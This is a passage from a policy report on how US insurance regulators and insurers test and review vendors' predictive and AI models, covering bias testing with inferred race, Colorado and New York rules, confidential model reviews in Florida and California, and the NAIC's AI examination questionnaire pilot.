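The results also depend on how the user applies the method. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) used 2010 census data and a 50% probability threshold, and its estimates correctly identified only 30% of Black voters in North Carolina. Overall accuracy was still 83%, because most voters are not Black. A vendor that reports only overall accuracy for its race estimates could therefore be missing most of the people its test is about.

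### How labelling errors distort a bias test

Labelling errors can make a biased decision rule pass the four-fifths test. Suppose the hypothetical insurer truly approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, a ratio of 0.75. It knows only the labels. Of the people labelled A, 90% belong to A and the rest to B. Of those labelled B, 70% belong to B and the rest to A. These shares are close to the 86% and 74% for white and Black labels in North Carolina. The insurer would observe these approval rates:

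- Labelled A: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%
- Labelled B: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% = 66%

The observed ratio is 66/78, or about 0.85, so the insurer wrongly passes.

With two groups, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by (a + b − 1), where a and b are the shares of correct labels. Here the multiplier is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, so a true gap of 20 percentage points appears as 12. An insurer that knew a and b could divide 12 by 0.6 to recover the true gap. It might estimate a and b by asking a random sample of customers their race, although those who answer may differ from the rest.

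This arithmetic assumes that the insurer approves members of group B at the same rate whether BIFSG labels them A or B, and likewise for group A. That is doubtful for a roof score, because the neighbourhood affects both the label and the roof. According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG often labels members of minorities as white if they live in affluent areas, where roofs may be newer.

In another hypothetical case, the insurer labels 10,000 applicants A and 5,000 B, with the same shares of errors as before. The 1,000 members of B labelled A live in richer areas, and the insurer approves 80% of them. The 1,500 members of A labelled B live in poorer areas, and it approves 60% of them. If the true approval rates are still 80% for A and 60% for B, the insurer now observes 83% for applicants labelled A and 56% for those labelled B.

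| How the insurer groups applicants | Approval rate, group A | Approval rate, group B | Ratio | Four-fifths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By true race | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | Fails |
| By label, with errors unrelated to approval | 78% | 66% | 0.85 | Passes |
| By label, with errors that follow the neighbourhood | 83% | 56% | 0.67 | Fails by a wider margin |

Xin and colleagues found both effects in real data. They matched the North Carolina voters with average car insurance premiums for each person's ZIP code, age group and sex. With self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Labelling errors that only mixed the groups would have reduced this gap to $1.71. But the gap measured with the labels was $3.42, because the errors were related to location and therefore to price. The gap was still larger with the labels than with self-reported race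 after the researchers accounted for age, sex and local economic conditions. The premiums were averages for a standard driver, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about what individual drivers paid.

The direction of the error also varied by group. For Hispanic voters, the gap was $3.55 with self-reported race and $3.32 with labels. An insurer therefore cannot apply the same correction to every result.

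Using the probabilities directly avoids assigning each customer to a single group. A customer with an 80% chance of being Black and a 20% chance of being white would count as 0.8 of a Black customer and 0.2 of a white one. The FTC used such weights when it had to estimate people's race. Weighting still gives a biased answer if the errors are related to the outcome. Other researchers, whose work Xin and colleagues review, instead calculate the full range of disparities consistent with the data. If that range runs from 0.70 to 0.90, the insurer has not passed a four-fifths test, even if its best estimate is 0.85.

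### Colorado's law and its unfinished testing rule

Colorado has gone further than most states in trying to make insurers test for bias. According to the legislature's summary, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), Senate Bill 21-169 prohibits insurers from unfairly discriminating by race, sex, disability or other listed characteristics in any insurance practice. It also prohibits them from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates on those grounds. The insurance commissioner adopts the rules for this second prohibition.

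Under the act, discrimination is unfair if an insurer's data or models correlate with a protected characteristic and produce a disproportionately negative outcome for people who have that characteristic. The outcome must also exceed what the insurer's losses and costs can reasonably explain, so an unequal approval rate alone does not break the law.

Colorado is applying its governance rules one line of insurance at a time. The regulation, adopted for life insurers in 2023, requires written policies for testing and monitoring outside data and models, with board oversight. The state extended it to private car and health insurers from 15 October 2025 and gave them until 1 July 2026 to put the required framework in place. According to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), the regulation explicitly counts telematics as outside data. The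 regulation does not cover home insurers, so the hypothetical insurer is subject to the act but not to these governance duties.

Colorado's final text was weaker than the December 2024 draft. Debevoise notes that the state dropped a proposal to make insurers document a bias evaluation of outside data. It also dropped a requirement that vendor oversight records include a check on whether the insurers were using the data and models as intended.

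Colorado had still not adopted a statistical test for bias by 10 June 2026, when it reissued a bulletin on the subject. In September 2023 it released a draft testing rule for life insurance underwriting that would have required insurers to estimate applicants' race using BIFSG. Debevoise objected that this would introduce a significant error rate. The American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version in June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025).

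That bulletin excuses life, car and health insurers from describing their bias tests in annual reports until a testing rule exists, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Colorado therefore has no numerical threshold in force, and an insurer can neither pass nor fail a state test, whether its adverse impact ratio is 0.85 or 0.75.

### New York's circular letter

New York's Department of Financial Services issued guidance in July 2024 instead of prescribing a formula. The guidance, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, applies to underwriting and pricing, as Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*. It does not cover a tool that only sets claim payments.

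The law firm Foley describes a three-step assessment:

1. The insurer checks whether its use of the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it finds none, it can stop.
2. If it finds one, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference. Without such a reason, it should change its practice.
3. If it has a reason, it searches for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still meet its business needs.

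According to *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance* (Gaul and Potesky, 2024), the first step covers protected groups whose membership the insurer knows or can reasonably infer by statistical methods. An insurer could use BIFSG to infer race, but, as in the dilution example, it might then observe a ratio of 0.85, find no disproportionate effect, and never look for a fairer method.

Like the Model Bulletin, the letter leaves the insurer responsible for what it buys, as Alston & Bird's *NYDFS Issues Final Circular Letter Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance* (2024) notes. The insurer cannot rely solely on a vendor's claim that a product does not discriminate, so it must still do the three-step assessment even if the vendor supplies a bias summary. For the third step, the insurer may need the vendor to build an alternative version of the model. Without access to the model, the insurer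 can still try different thresholds, drop the score or compare the score with a simple model based on roof age and material.

### Whether unequal outcomes that reflect risk are unfair

Even a perfect test would not settle what counts as unfair. The hypothetical insurer might learn that an accurate score leads it to reject Black applicants twice as often as white applicants, because the Black applicants' roofs are older and produce more claims.

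Insurers argue that prices should follow expected costs, since otherwise low-risk customers pay for high-risk ones. In the FTC study, drivers in the lowest tenth of credit-based scores cost insurers 1.7 times as much in property damage claims as those in the highest tenth, after accounting for age, driving record and other factors. June Holmes, then interim head of an insurers' trade group, said that using credit information meant many consumers paid less, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Finds Use of Credit Helps Consumers, Insurer Group Says* (2007). Insurers also told the FTC that more precise pricing let them cover riskier customers they would otherwise have turned away, but the agency received no data to check this claim.

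Actuaries supplied much of the early public evidence for the insurers' position. In 2000 James Monaghan, an actuary at MetLife, found that losses relative to premiums were often about 50% higher for car insurance and over 90% higher for home insurance among customers with the worst credit histories. EPIC's actuaries found in 2003 that the link between credit and car claims remained after they controlled for most other risk factors. Actuaries usually judge a rating factor by whether it predicts cost, and do not need to know why.

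Consumer advocates find that standard too weak. Norma Garcia of Consumers Union said it was unfair to charge people with spotless driving records more because of their credit, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer group says FTC report proves credit scoring costs minorities* (2007). She wanted premiums to depend on the risk of an accident rather than on "a consumer's bill paying record". The FTC could not determine why credit scores predict claims. This objection is weaker against a roof score, because it is obvious why a worn roof leads to claims.

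Advocates also object to the unequal results themselves. In its *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169* (2021), Consumer Reports criticised the use of credit history, education and occupation, and backed a ban on practices that treat customers differently by race "directly or indirectly". Such a ban could cover even an accurate roof score if one racial group had older roofs.

Insurers can reply that the FTC found only a small proxy effect, and that the scores predicted claims within each racial group, which they could not have done if they measured only race. But advocates can also object that the scores lead to higher prices for African Americans, whether or not they act as a proxy for race. Even after the FTC accounted for race and income, using the scores raised predicted costs for African Americans by 8.9%. Advocates can accept that this increase accurately reflects claims and still consider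 it unfair to charge for it.

Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination is closer to the insurers' view, because it allows differences that losses and costs explain. New York's third step gives the advocates more, because an insurer with a good reason for a disparity should still look for a way to reduce it. How much that helps depends on whether a model can narrow the differences and still predict risk effectively. The FTC tried to build one by controlling for race, training only on white customers, and giving less weight to the variables that differed most between groups. None of its models met both goals. The agency cautioned that such a model might still be possible, and its experiments covered only credit data.

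Both sides should object if a score overstates one group's risk, and an insurer can test for this by comparing claims among customers with similar scores. Suppose the worst roof band contains 1,000 policies from each of two groups, and 100 policyholders in group A file a claim but only 70 in group B do. That difference is about 2.4 standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The score probably overstates group B's risk, perhaps because more of its houses stand under trees.

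If labelling errors were unrelated to claims, an insurer using BIFSG labels that are 90% and 70% correct would expect to see 97 and 79 claims instead. That difference is only about 1.4 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The insurer would need about 2.8 times as many policies to detect the fault as reliably as with true race data.

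## Confidential review of vendor models by regulators and expert panels

An insurer that tests a roof score from outside cannot tell whether the vendor used data on race, or whether the training photographs revealed later claims. To check this, someone has to look inside the model, but a vendor with 50 customers will not want 50 teams of auditors doing so. The vendor can instead show the model to one trusted reviewer that promises confidentiality and reports only its conclusion to others. In insurance, the reviewer is usually a state insurance department or a panel of experts that the state appoints.

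A shared review can save a lot of work. If 50 insurers each commissioned an independent audit of the roof score at the $150,000 assumed earlier, the audits would cost $7.5 million in total. If those insurers operate in ten states and each state reviews the model once, the vendor answers ten sets of questions instead of 50.

Most of these reviews are part of a rate filing. The insurance department's actuaries send the insurer questions and objections, and the insurer answers them, changes the filing or withdraws it. When a price depends on a purchased model, the insurer often needs the vendor to answer questions about it.

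### Scores that vendors file themselves

Credit-based insurance scores raised this problem early, because a few vendors sold scores to many insurers and did not want their formulas in public filings. Many states passed laws resembling a 2002 model act from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers. The model act requires insurers to file the scoring models they use, lets a vendor file on their behalf and treats the filing as a trade secret. A direct filing typically works like this:

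1. The vendor sends the state its scoring formula, a description of the data behind it and evidence that the scores predict claims.
2. The department puts its questions to the vendor.
3. If the department accepts the model, the vendor gives its customers the filing number.
4. Each insurer cites that number in its own filing and justifies the discounts and surcharges it attaches to the scores.

The Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions normally asks an insurer for the qualifications of the people who built a model. An insurer that bought the model from a rate service or advisory organisation, a company that supplies pricing material to insurers, can give a contact or a filing number instead. Such companies have long dealt directly with regulators. ISO, the best known, files estimates of claims costs in every state each year, according to United Policyholders' *regulators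 and the predictive modeling challenge*.

The vendor pays to prepare the filing, and the department's staff review it as part of their normal work. Where state law sets a deadline for responding, it is often 30 days, according to a draft NAIC manual (2025). The public can usually see what an insurer charges for each band of scores, but not the formula that puts a customer in a band.

Each state decides separately, and there seems to be no national count of the credit models states have reviewed or the changes they have required. Some have pressed for more evidence. *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, reported that Maine's insurance bureau had begun demanding previously undisclosed details about models that use credit-based scores. R Street objected that some states were applying recommendations the NAIC had not finished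 drafting.

Direct filing does not work everywhere. The NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (draft, July 2026) acknowledges that some states can judge only an insurer's rates and have no power to approve a vendor's model separately. In those states, the regulator would treat the vendor's filing as part of each insurer's. The draft also proposes a registry of vendors and would let regulators bar insurers from using a model if the vendor refused to provide requested information.

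ZestyAI, which sells property scores that draw on satellite and aerial images, has taken its models through review state by state. Its wildfire score, Z-FIRE, uses data from more than 2,000 past fires, topography and each property's features. *ZestyAI's AI-Powered Wildfire Risk Model Available for Immediate Use in California*, a company announcement carried by FF News, says California's most recent approval of a rate filing that included Z-FIRE was in 2024. Insurers use the score to charge different prices for different houses, and ZestyAI told them they could keep filing it without taking it through the state's newer review of catastrophe models.

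State-by-state review slows updates. If the hypothetical roof vendor retrains its software, it may need ten new approvals, and its customers could be using different versions in different states until the last state approves the new one.

### NAIC staff who review models for states

A department without enough modelling experts can send a car or home insurance model to the NAIC, which began building a review team in 2018. The service is free to states. Under the draft manual, a review has these steps:

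1. The state signs a confidentiality agreement and checks a shared database to see whether the NAIC has already reviewed the model.
2. The state collects the documents on the NAIC's checklist from the insurer.
3. NAIC staff reply within two business days with a date by which they can finish.
4. The staff write a technical report, and the state decides what to ask the insurer.
5. The staff check the insurer's answers, aiming to finish within 30 days of receiving them, and suggest a call if important questions remain.
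6. The report goes into the database, where regulators from every state that has signed the agreement can read it.

The staff review the documents in the filing without running the model. *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?* (Perez and Kloese, 2026) shows what such a review can reveal. The two NAIC reviewers invented a 40-page car insurance filing and planted 30 faults in it. They generated 100 random variables, kept the three with the best p-values and gave them names such as recent purchases of Coldplay tickets and electric guitars.

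Useless variables can look useful when a modeller tries enough of them. If 100 useless variables each have a 5% chance of passing a significance test, about five will pass by luck. Two of the three useless variables in the invented filing, including the concert tickets, passed all its statistical tests. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many variables the modeller tried, which the filing omitted. An insurer with only the model's outputs could not find this out.

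The NAIC's team does not recommend that a state accept or reject a model. It also does not test whether a model's variables correlate with race or have unequal effects on different groups, so each state has to get that evidence elsewhere.

The public learns almost nothing from these reviews. The reports are for regulators only, and the NAIC does not release the list of states that have signed up. The draft manual gives no count of completed reviews, and outsiders cannot tell how often the team's questions led an insurer or vendor to change a model.

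### Florida's hurricane commission

Florida created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, when insurers were turning to catastrophe models after Hurricane Andrew. Its members include state officials, an insurer's actuary and university experts in fields such as statistics and meteorology. The commission writes standards for hurricane models and decides whether each model meets them. It has worked on a two-year cycle since 2009, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*.

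A vendor first submits a long document explaining how its model meets each standard, with results for test cases that the commission has chosen. The standards cover storms, damage to buildings, statistics, actuarial calculations and software. The commission then sends a team of outside specialists in these fields to the vendor's offices for several days. The team can examine code and data that the vendor would not publish, and can ask the vendor's staff to demonstrate how the model produces its results. The vendor can correct problems before the commission votes, and the team may return to check the corrections.

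The vendor can explain its trade secrets in a closed session of the commission's meeting. The Florida Senate's *Senate Bill sb1478c2* (2005) proposed closing only the part of a meeting in which members discuss those secrets. The statute now has exemptions for both records and meetings, as the title of the Florida Senate's *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology; public records exemption* (2020) indicates. Florida Senate staff justified the secrecy by arguing that a competitor with all of a model's internal details could copy it, and the vendor would lose its entire value.

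Vendors pay for their own preparation, and the state's hurricane catastrophe fund pays for the commission's staff and expenses. The fund collects premiums from insurers and in return covers part of their hurricane losses. A typical review cycle covers about half a dozen models and takes many months from submission to vote. The number of models accepted is a poor measure of how many changes the commission required, because a vendor that fixes a fault after the team's visit can still win acceptance in the same cycle.

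The public can read the standards, the test results, and the vendor's submission with its secrets removed, and can watch the commission vote. An insurer that uses a model to justify its hurricane rates is legally required to use one the commission has accepted, and cannot adjust it to get a different result.

### California's wildfire reviews

California did not let home insurers use wildfire catastrophe models to project their total losses until December 2024. Its new rules created a voluntary model review called the Pre-Application Required Information Determination, or PRID. The review produces a list of the information an insurer must include when it files rates that rely on the model. A state official called the Model Advisor runs the review and can hire outside experts.

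According to the California Department of Insurance's *PRID Procedure Q&A* (2025), anyone may ask to take part in the procedure, but they must sign a nondisclosure agreement before the vendor shares any secrets. The vendor presents the model and runs test cases that the Model Advisor chooses. The information on the final list stays confidential until an insurer files rates using the model, so a vendor can prevent its release by keeping the model out of rate filings.

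Verisk, a large supplier of insurance data and models, was the first vendor to finish the review. It applied on 2 January 2025, and the review took 154 days, from 20 February to the state's determination on 24 July. The California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025) describes 13 meetings with the vendor and participants. The Model Advisor read documents on the model's methods, input and output logs, and version records. The advisor also supplied data for tests of how the results changed with vegetation, building features and policy terms, and concluded that the results were consistent with the methods Verisk had described.

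The determination lasts four years unless Verisk makes a substantive change to the model. *The First PRID* (Wittasek), a fire engineer's account of the case, stresses that the determination does not approve the model for any rate filing. Each insurer still has to show that its own rates are justified.

By April 2026 the state had also issued determinations for models from Moody's and Karen Clark & Company, so three of the first four reviews had succeeded. The exception was Cotality's model, for which the state refused a determination after about three months. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Declination to Specify Required Model Information* (2025), the Model Advisor could not identify a set of information that would show the 2022 version met the rules, which call for the best available science.

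Cotality submitted a newer version, which the state began reviewing in January 2026. In August, Cotality was trying again, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Third time lucky?* (2026). The refusal gave the company a strong reason to change its model but did not force it to.

### What approval leaves to the insurer

A model that works well overall can still suit a particular insurer badly. Even if a state confirmed the roof vendor's 92% average and accepted the score, the score would be less accurate for the hypothetical insurer because so many of its houses are under trees. The state's approval might even make matters worse if the insurer took it as a reason to skip its own tests.

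Reviewers can reduce this problem by requiring error rates for each type of house. California has taken a step towards this. The vendor must give each insurer the information on the state's list, and the insurer completes worksheets with its own data. The NAIC's July 2026 framework would likewise leave insurers to check that a model suits their customers and to validate and monitor it.

A rate review also covers only the uses that the insurer files. The roof vendor might get approval for a score that adjusts prices by up to 10%, then sell the same score to the claims department as evidence that a roof was failing before a storm. The framework covers pricing and underwriting but not claims, so a reviewer under it would have no reason to test the claims use.

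### Too few reviewers

To save its team's time, the NAIC's draft manual limits reviews, with some exceptions, to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors that operate in at least ten states. A state can normally send the team no more than two new models a month. The roof vendor, with customers in ten states, would just qualify, but a start-up selling in four probably would not, even though regulators may know least about its model.

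Some states sign the NAIC agreement in case their only modelling expert resigns. Florida has also had trouble filling the expert seats on its commission. In January 2025, a statistics expert chaired the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025), and an insurance industry actuary was vice chair. By August 2026, both seats were vacant, as were the seats for experts in meteorology, computer systems and insurance finance (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, 2026). The professional team can still supply expertise, but the voting members have to judge its advice.

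AI could help small teams review filings. Perez and Kloese gave their invented filing to four AI systems, which found between 2 and 14 of the 30 faults. After the two reviewers made their questions more specific, the systems found between 10 and 14. Most of the systems were versions from late 2025. Newer ones would probably do better, judging by GPT-6 Astra's success in finding planted flaws by querying stroke models (described earlier), although reading a filing is a different task.

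Confidentiality makes AI help harder to use. The NAIC's AI assistant runs inside its secure systems, but in April 2026 it could not open documents labelled as more sensitive than public. Staff could use it to write code or look up modelling problems, but not to read a vendor's confidential documents.

### Consumer advocates and secrecy

Consumer advocates object that secret reviews exclude the people most likely to challenge a model. Before California adopted its rules, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog (2024) complained that they set no uniform standards for wildfire models and did not require the state to approve the models. *Broken Promise*, which the group wrote after taking part in the first reviews, adds that vendors did not have to give regulators or the public access to the models themselves.

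The complaint about access is partly right. The Model Advisor chose the test data, but Verisk ran the tests. This is better than a demonstration in which the vendor also picks the examples, and the advisor can check the results against the version records and output logs. Still, having Verisk run the tests makes unplanned follow-up tests harder, and the advisor has to trust that Verisk ran the right version.

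Cost also keeps advocates out. California normally lets groups claim compensation for useful work in rate cases. The Model Advisor ruled that participants in a model review can claim only after the state has decided a later rate application that relies on the model. Wittasek gives the example of a group that spends $200,000 worth of lawyers' time on a review, then waits two years for payment or never gets it because no insurer files a rate application that uses the model. Groups also have only five business days after the public notice to ask to take part. For Cotality's second review, the California Department of Insurance's *Initiation of PRID Procedure* (2026) lists the vendor and participants from an insurance agency and a local fire-safety group, but none from a consumer advocacy group.

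California's main reply is that the secrecy is temporary. Once an insurer files rates using a model, the information on the state's list becomes public, and advocates can use it to challenge the rates. Wittasek expects this to expose the model to a full challenge, while Consumer Watchdog says the model's inner workings will stay secret. Who is right depends on how much the state listed, because the vendor does not have to publish anything else.

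In *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes*, Balber (2026) counts ten home insurers that have sought increases under the new rules, so information on at least some of the models should now be public. Balber, who runs Consumer Watchdog, compares the $571 million in increases with 12,000 new policies, or about $47,000 per policy. This comparison helps assess whether California got enough new coverage in return for allowing the models, but it does not show whether the models overstate fire losses, since the increases fall mainly on existing customers.

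California has since made another part of the process more open. In October 2026 it announced a voluntary procedure under which the department can publish its initial analysis of an insurer's proposed rates before the insurer formally applies, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adds Voluntary Review Before Insurers File Rate Applications* (2026). Outsiders could then see where the state's figures differ from the insurer's, but that alone would not show how a vendor's model works.

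Florida instead gives its insurance consumer advocate a seat on the commission. The state's trade-secret law also covers material that vendors give the advocate, so the advocate can see it without making it public. But the advocate is a state official, and independent groups have no equivalent right to see this material.

### Public models for comparison

A state can also pay for a model that anyone may inspect. Florida funded university researchers to build a public hurricane model, and the commission holds it to the same standards as private models, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission On Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds 2-Day Meeting* (2007).

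Regulators can use a public model to question a secret one. Suppose an insurer's vendor predicts average hurricane losses of $40 million a year, and the public model predicts $28 million for the same houses. The $12 million gap does not show which model is wrong, but the regulator can run the public model county by county and ask the insurer for the vendor's figures in the same form. If $9 million of the gap comes from older houses in two coastal counties, the regulator knows to ask about those houses. A consumer group can ask about them too, without having seen the vendor's code.

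Agreement between two models is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because their builders often rely on the same storm records and engineering research. A public model also costs money to maintain, and it can become less accurate than the vendors' models if they have better claims data.

California has decided to build a public wildfire model, but too late for it to be used in the first reviews. The governor signed the law in autumn 2025, and a California Department of Insurance timeline shows that the state was still looking for universities to lead the work in March 2026. The state may soon need a model for its own use. Jane Kim, the incoming insurance commissioner, wants California to sell wildfire insurance itself, according to Claims Journal's *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance* (2026).

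### Conditions for a trusted reviewer

Confidential review has worked best where the reviewer's conclusion has legal consequences, the parties know the standards in advance, the model stays the same for long enough, and its output can be compared with actual losses. Florida's commission comes closest to meeting all four conditions.

| Condition | Credit scores filed by vendors | NAIC staff | Florida commission | California wildfire review |
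|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | The state can usually reject the filing | None, because the state decides | Insurers cannot base hurricane rates on an unaccepted model | Insurers can still file a refused model, but with no agreed list of what to disclose |
| Agreed standards | Differ by state | Shared checklist | Published before vendors submit | Published checklist, which the reviewer can add to |
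| Stable version | A new version usually needs a new filing | The report covers the filed version | Accepted version, reviewed again in a later cycle | Four years, unless the model changes substantively |
| Measurable losses | Very many ordinary claims | Usually many ordinary claims | Few hurricanes, but many claims from each | Few large fires, but many claims from each |

The power to refuse a filing matters because a vendor or insurer can otherwise ignore awkward questions. December 2025 minutes of an NAIC task force (NAIC, 2025) record that Pennsylvania had just held up an insurer's filing over one rating category. Customers whose territory was unknown would have paid a rate more than 1,000% higher than other customers. The state had to raise the matter three times before the insurer removed the proposal, which allowed the filing to be approved. NAIC staff might find the same fault, but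 they would need a state to act on it.

Standards help only if vendors do not control them. In 2007, Florida's commission rejected nearly all the changes that private modelling companies proposed to its standards, according to Colodny Fass. The California Department of Insurance responded to some of the early criticism with its *Wildfire Catastrophe Model Checklist* (2025), which includes technical guidelines and test cases. A reviewer of roof scores would first have to decide what counts as a failing roof.

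Frequent updates can make a careful review out of date before it ends. If the roof vendor retrained its software every three months, it would replace the model at least once during a review as long as Verisk's, and the reviewer could approve a version that no customer still used. One solution is to freeze the version that insurers use for pricing while the vendor develops the next one, with an exception for urgent corrections. Another is to set in advance how far scores can move before the vendor needs a new review.

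A reviewer can check a model's predictions against actual losses without relying on the vendor's explanation. For a credit score, the reviewer can use hundreds of thousands of ordinary claims, but the check is much harder for rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe model predicts that an insurer will lose $500 million or more in one year out of 100, when the true figure is one in 50. The chance of 30 years without such a loss is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, if the model is right, and 0.98³⁰, or 55%, if it is wrong. Thirty years without such a loss would therefore be very weak evidence that the model is right.

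The reviewer can still test parts of the model. A single hurricane produces thousands of claims from houses that faced different wind speeds, enough to check the predicted damage at each speed. The reviewer can separately check the predicted frequency of strong winds against records of past storms. Florida's standards treat these two parts separately, so a meteorologist and an engineer can each look for errors that a comparison of total losses would miss.

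## What examinations and lawsuits bring to light

Florida and California study a model before insurers base rates on it. State insurance departments can also examine the insurer afterwards. A financial examination checks whether the insurer can pay its claims, and a market conduct examination checks how it treats customers. In either one, examiners can demand internal records and question staff, but they usually have to go through the insurer to get information about a vendor's model. People who believe a model harmed them can also sue, and a court can order the insurer, and sometimes the vendor, to produce documents.

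### The examiner's questionnaire

The NAIC has drafted a standard set of questions for examiners, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*. Version 5.0, released for comment in September 2026, has four exhibits. States can choose which exhibits to send and can change the questions. They keep the answers confidential as far as their own laws allow.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | What an examiner would learn about the hypothetical roof score |
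|---|---|---|
| A | Counts of AI systems and models by business area, and a list of models with their uses and risk ratings | The insurer uses a model in underwriting |
| B | Its AIS Program, described in a narrative or a checklist | How the insurer says it tests vendors' products |
| C | Details of each high-risk model, including its version, origin, limitations and tests | The vendor's name and the date of the last test |
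| D | The data behind a model, in 25 categories, with the source of each | The score uses aerial images from a named supplier |

An examiner would normally start with Exhibit A and use the answers to decide whether to go further. But Exhibit A does not separate purchased models from the insurer's own, and the model list has no field for the vendor. An insurer that built its only model could therefore give the same answers as one that bought a model it cannot inspect.

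The hypothetical insurer might also leave the roof score out of its count of models that directly affect consumers. That count covers models that make a decision or suggest one to a person. The supplement has a separate category, "support", for systems that provide information without suggesting a decision. If underwriters receive only a number, the insurer could classify the score as "support", even if the underwriters refuse to renew policies for nearly every house below a certain score. Exhibit C leaves similar room for judgement, because insurers set their own criteria for high-risk models.

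Exhibit B contains the main questions on vendors. In the narrative version, the insurer describes the validation and testing of "third-party vendor-supplied AI Systems". For models it built itself, the insurer must also state whether the testers were independent of the developers. The vendor question has no such requirement, so an insurer could answer it by summarising the vendor's own validation report. The examiner should therefore ask who ran each test and whose houses were in the test data.

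A separate question in Exhibit B covers AI that outside actuaries, claims firms and other professionals use on the insurer's behalf. The insurer may not have chosen these tools, and its purchasing department may not know about them.

In the checklist version, the insurer identifies the document and page where it sets standards for choosing AI vendors and where it covers how it governs, monitors and tests the systems they develop. Having to give a page number makes it harder for an insurer to claim a policy that does not exist, but the insurer may still not follow the policy it cites.

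For each model in Exhibit C, the insurer states whether the developer was internal, an "owned" third party, a "true third party" or a mix. The supplement does not define an owned third party, but the term presumably means a vendor in the same corporate group. The distinction is useful because a group that owns the vendor can tell it to open the model to the insurer, and so has a weaker excuse for not knowing how the model works.

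The insurer also states whether it bought the model ready-made or had the vendor develop it specially, and whether it can modify the model. If the insurer can adjust the roof score's settings, it may have caused some of the errors itself. If not, it could still have changed its renewal threshold or stopped using the score, and the examiner can ask why it did neither.

Exhibit D is harder to complete for a purchased model. The insurer leaves a row blank if the developer did not use that kind of data. But an insurer that does not know whether the roof vendor trained its model on neighbourhood demographics might also leave that row blank, and the examiner could wrongly conclude that the vendor did not use them.

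The examiner can learn more by comparing the answers with other records. Suppose the insurer reports that it uses version 4.3 of the roof software and last tested the software in March. If the vendor's release notes show that version 4.3 came out in June, the insurer has never tested the version it uses.

The examiner can also draw a random sample of decisions. If wrong scores caused 5% of non-renewals, a random sample of 60 non-renewals would include at least one such case about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But the examiner could recognise the error only if the file contained a photograph or an inspection report. If each file held just an address and a score, all 60 decisions might look sound.

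### The 12-state pilot

The NAIC tested the questionnaire from March to September 2026 in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. According to the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), some states used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it as a separate inquiry. Officials from the 12 states met nearly every week to compare experiences.

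The pilot was small. In December 2025, Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, said ten insurers were set to take part (Hilton, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). The NAIC's four AI surveys, by comparison, drew 641 responses. Some states had not sent their questions by the summer because they were waiting for scheduled examinations, according to NAIC (2026) meeting materials. The working group warned that some pilots might run past September.

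The published results concern the questionnaire rather than the insurers. The NAIC's staff summary, *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, lists the main revisions. Version 5.0 explicitly requests a list of models, which earlier drafts had only implied. It also adds a question on explainability, a request for more detail on who developed each model, and the checklist item on how insurers oversee vendors' models. The NAIC added that item after the pilot had begun, so the pilot is weak evidence of how well insurers can answer it. The states have not published how many insurers had tested their vendors' models or what examiners did about those that had not.

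It is unclear whether the NAIC has adopted a final version. The working group planned two rounds of public comment and then a vote on version 7.0 at the Fall National Meeting. The schedule in the NAIC's *2026 Charges* lists public discussions on 8 October and 2 November and a session at the Fall meeting on 16 November, but no result. In early December the supplement was not among the drafts in the NAIC's *Exposure Document Index*. This could mean that it had been adopted, or that the comment period had closed and the vote had been postponed. Even a final version would be optional for states.

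Two of the pilot states are going further. California is asking insurers about their use of AI and plans a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Rodriguez reported in December that Connecticut had proposed ongoing tests, which could let examiners review test results instead of descriptions of testing.

### What insurers objected to

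Before the pilot, insurers worried that a test of the questions would become an examination of their conduct. A law firm article, Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI systems evaluation tool*, describes the pilot as partly "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could influence which risks regulators pursue.

The American Council of Life Insurers, whose 275 members hold 93% of the industry's assets, asked regulators in a December 2025 letter, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, to make participation voluntary and take no punitive measures during the pilot. It also asked them not to use the findings in later examinations in ways that would unfairly prejudice participating companies.

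Such promises might have made insurers more candid. However, a voluntary pilot would probably attract companies that already had good records, so regulators would learn less about the rest. A department that found illegal claim denials during the pilot could also hardly ignore them.

The trade group's other objections concerned the amount of work. It wanted initial requests limited to Exhibit A and asked the NAIC to drop Exhibit D, which it called "overly burdensome". It also objected that counting indirect effects on consumers would bring AI embedded in common products into scope. Because different states might ask the same company for the same information, the group wanted states to accept answers from the previous 12 months.

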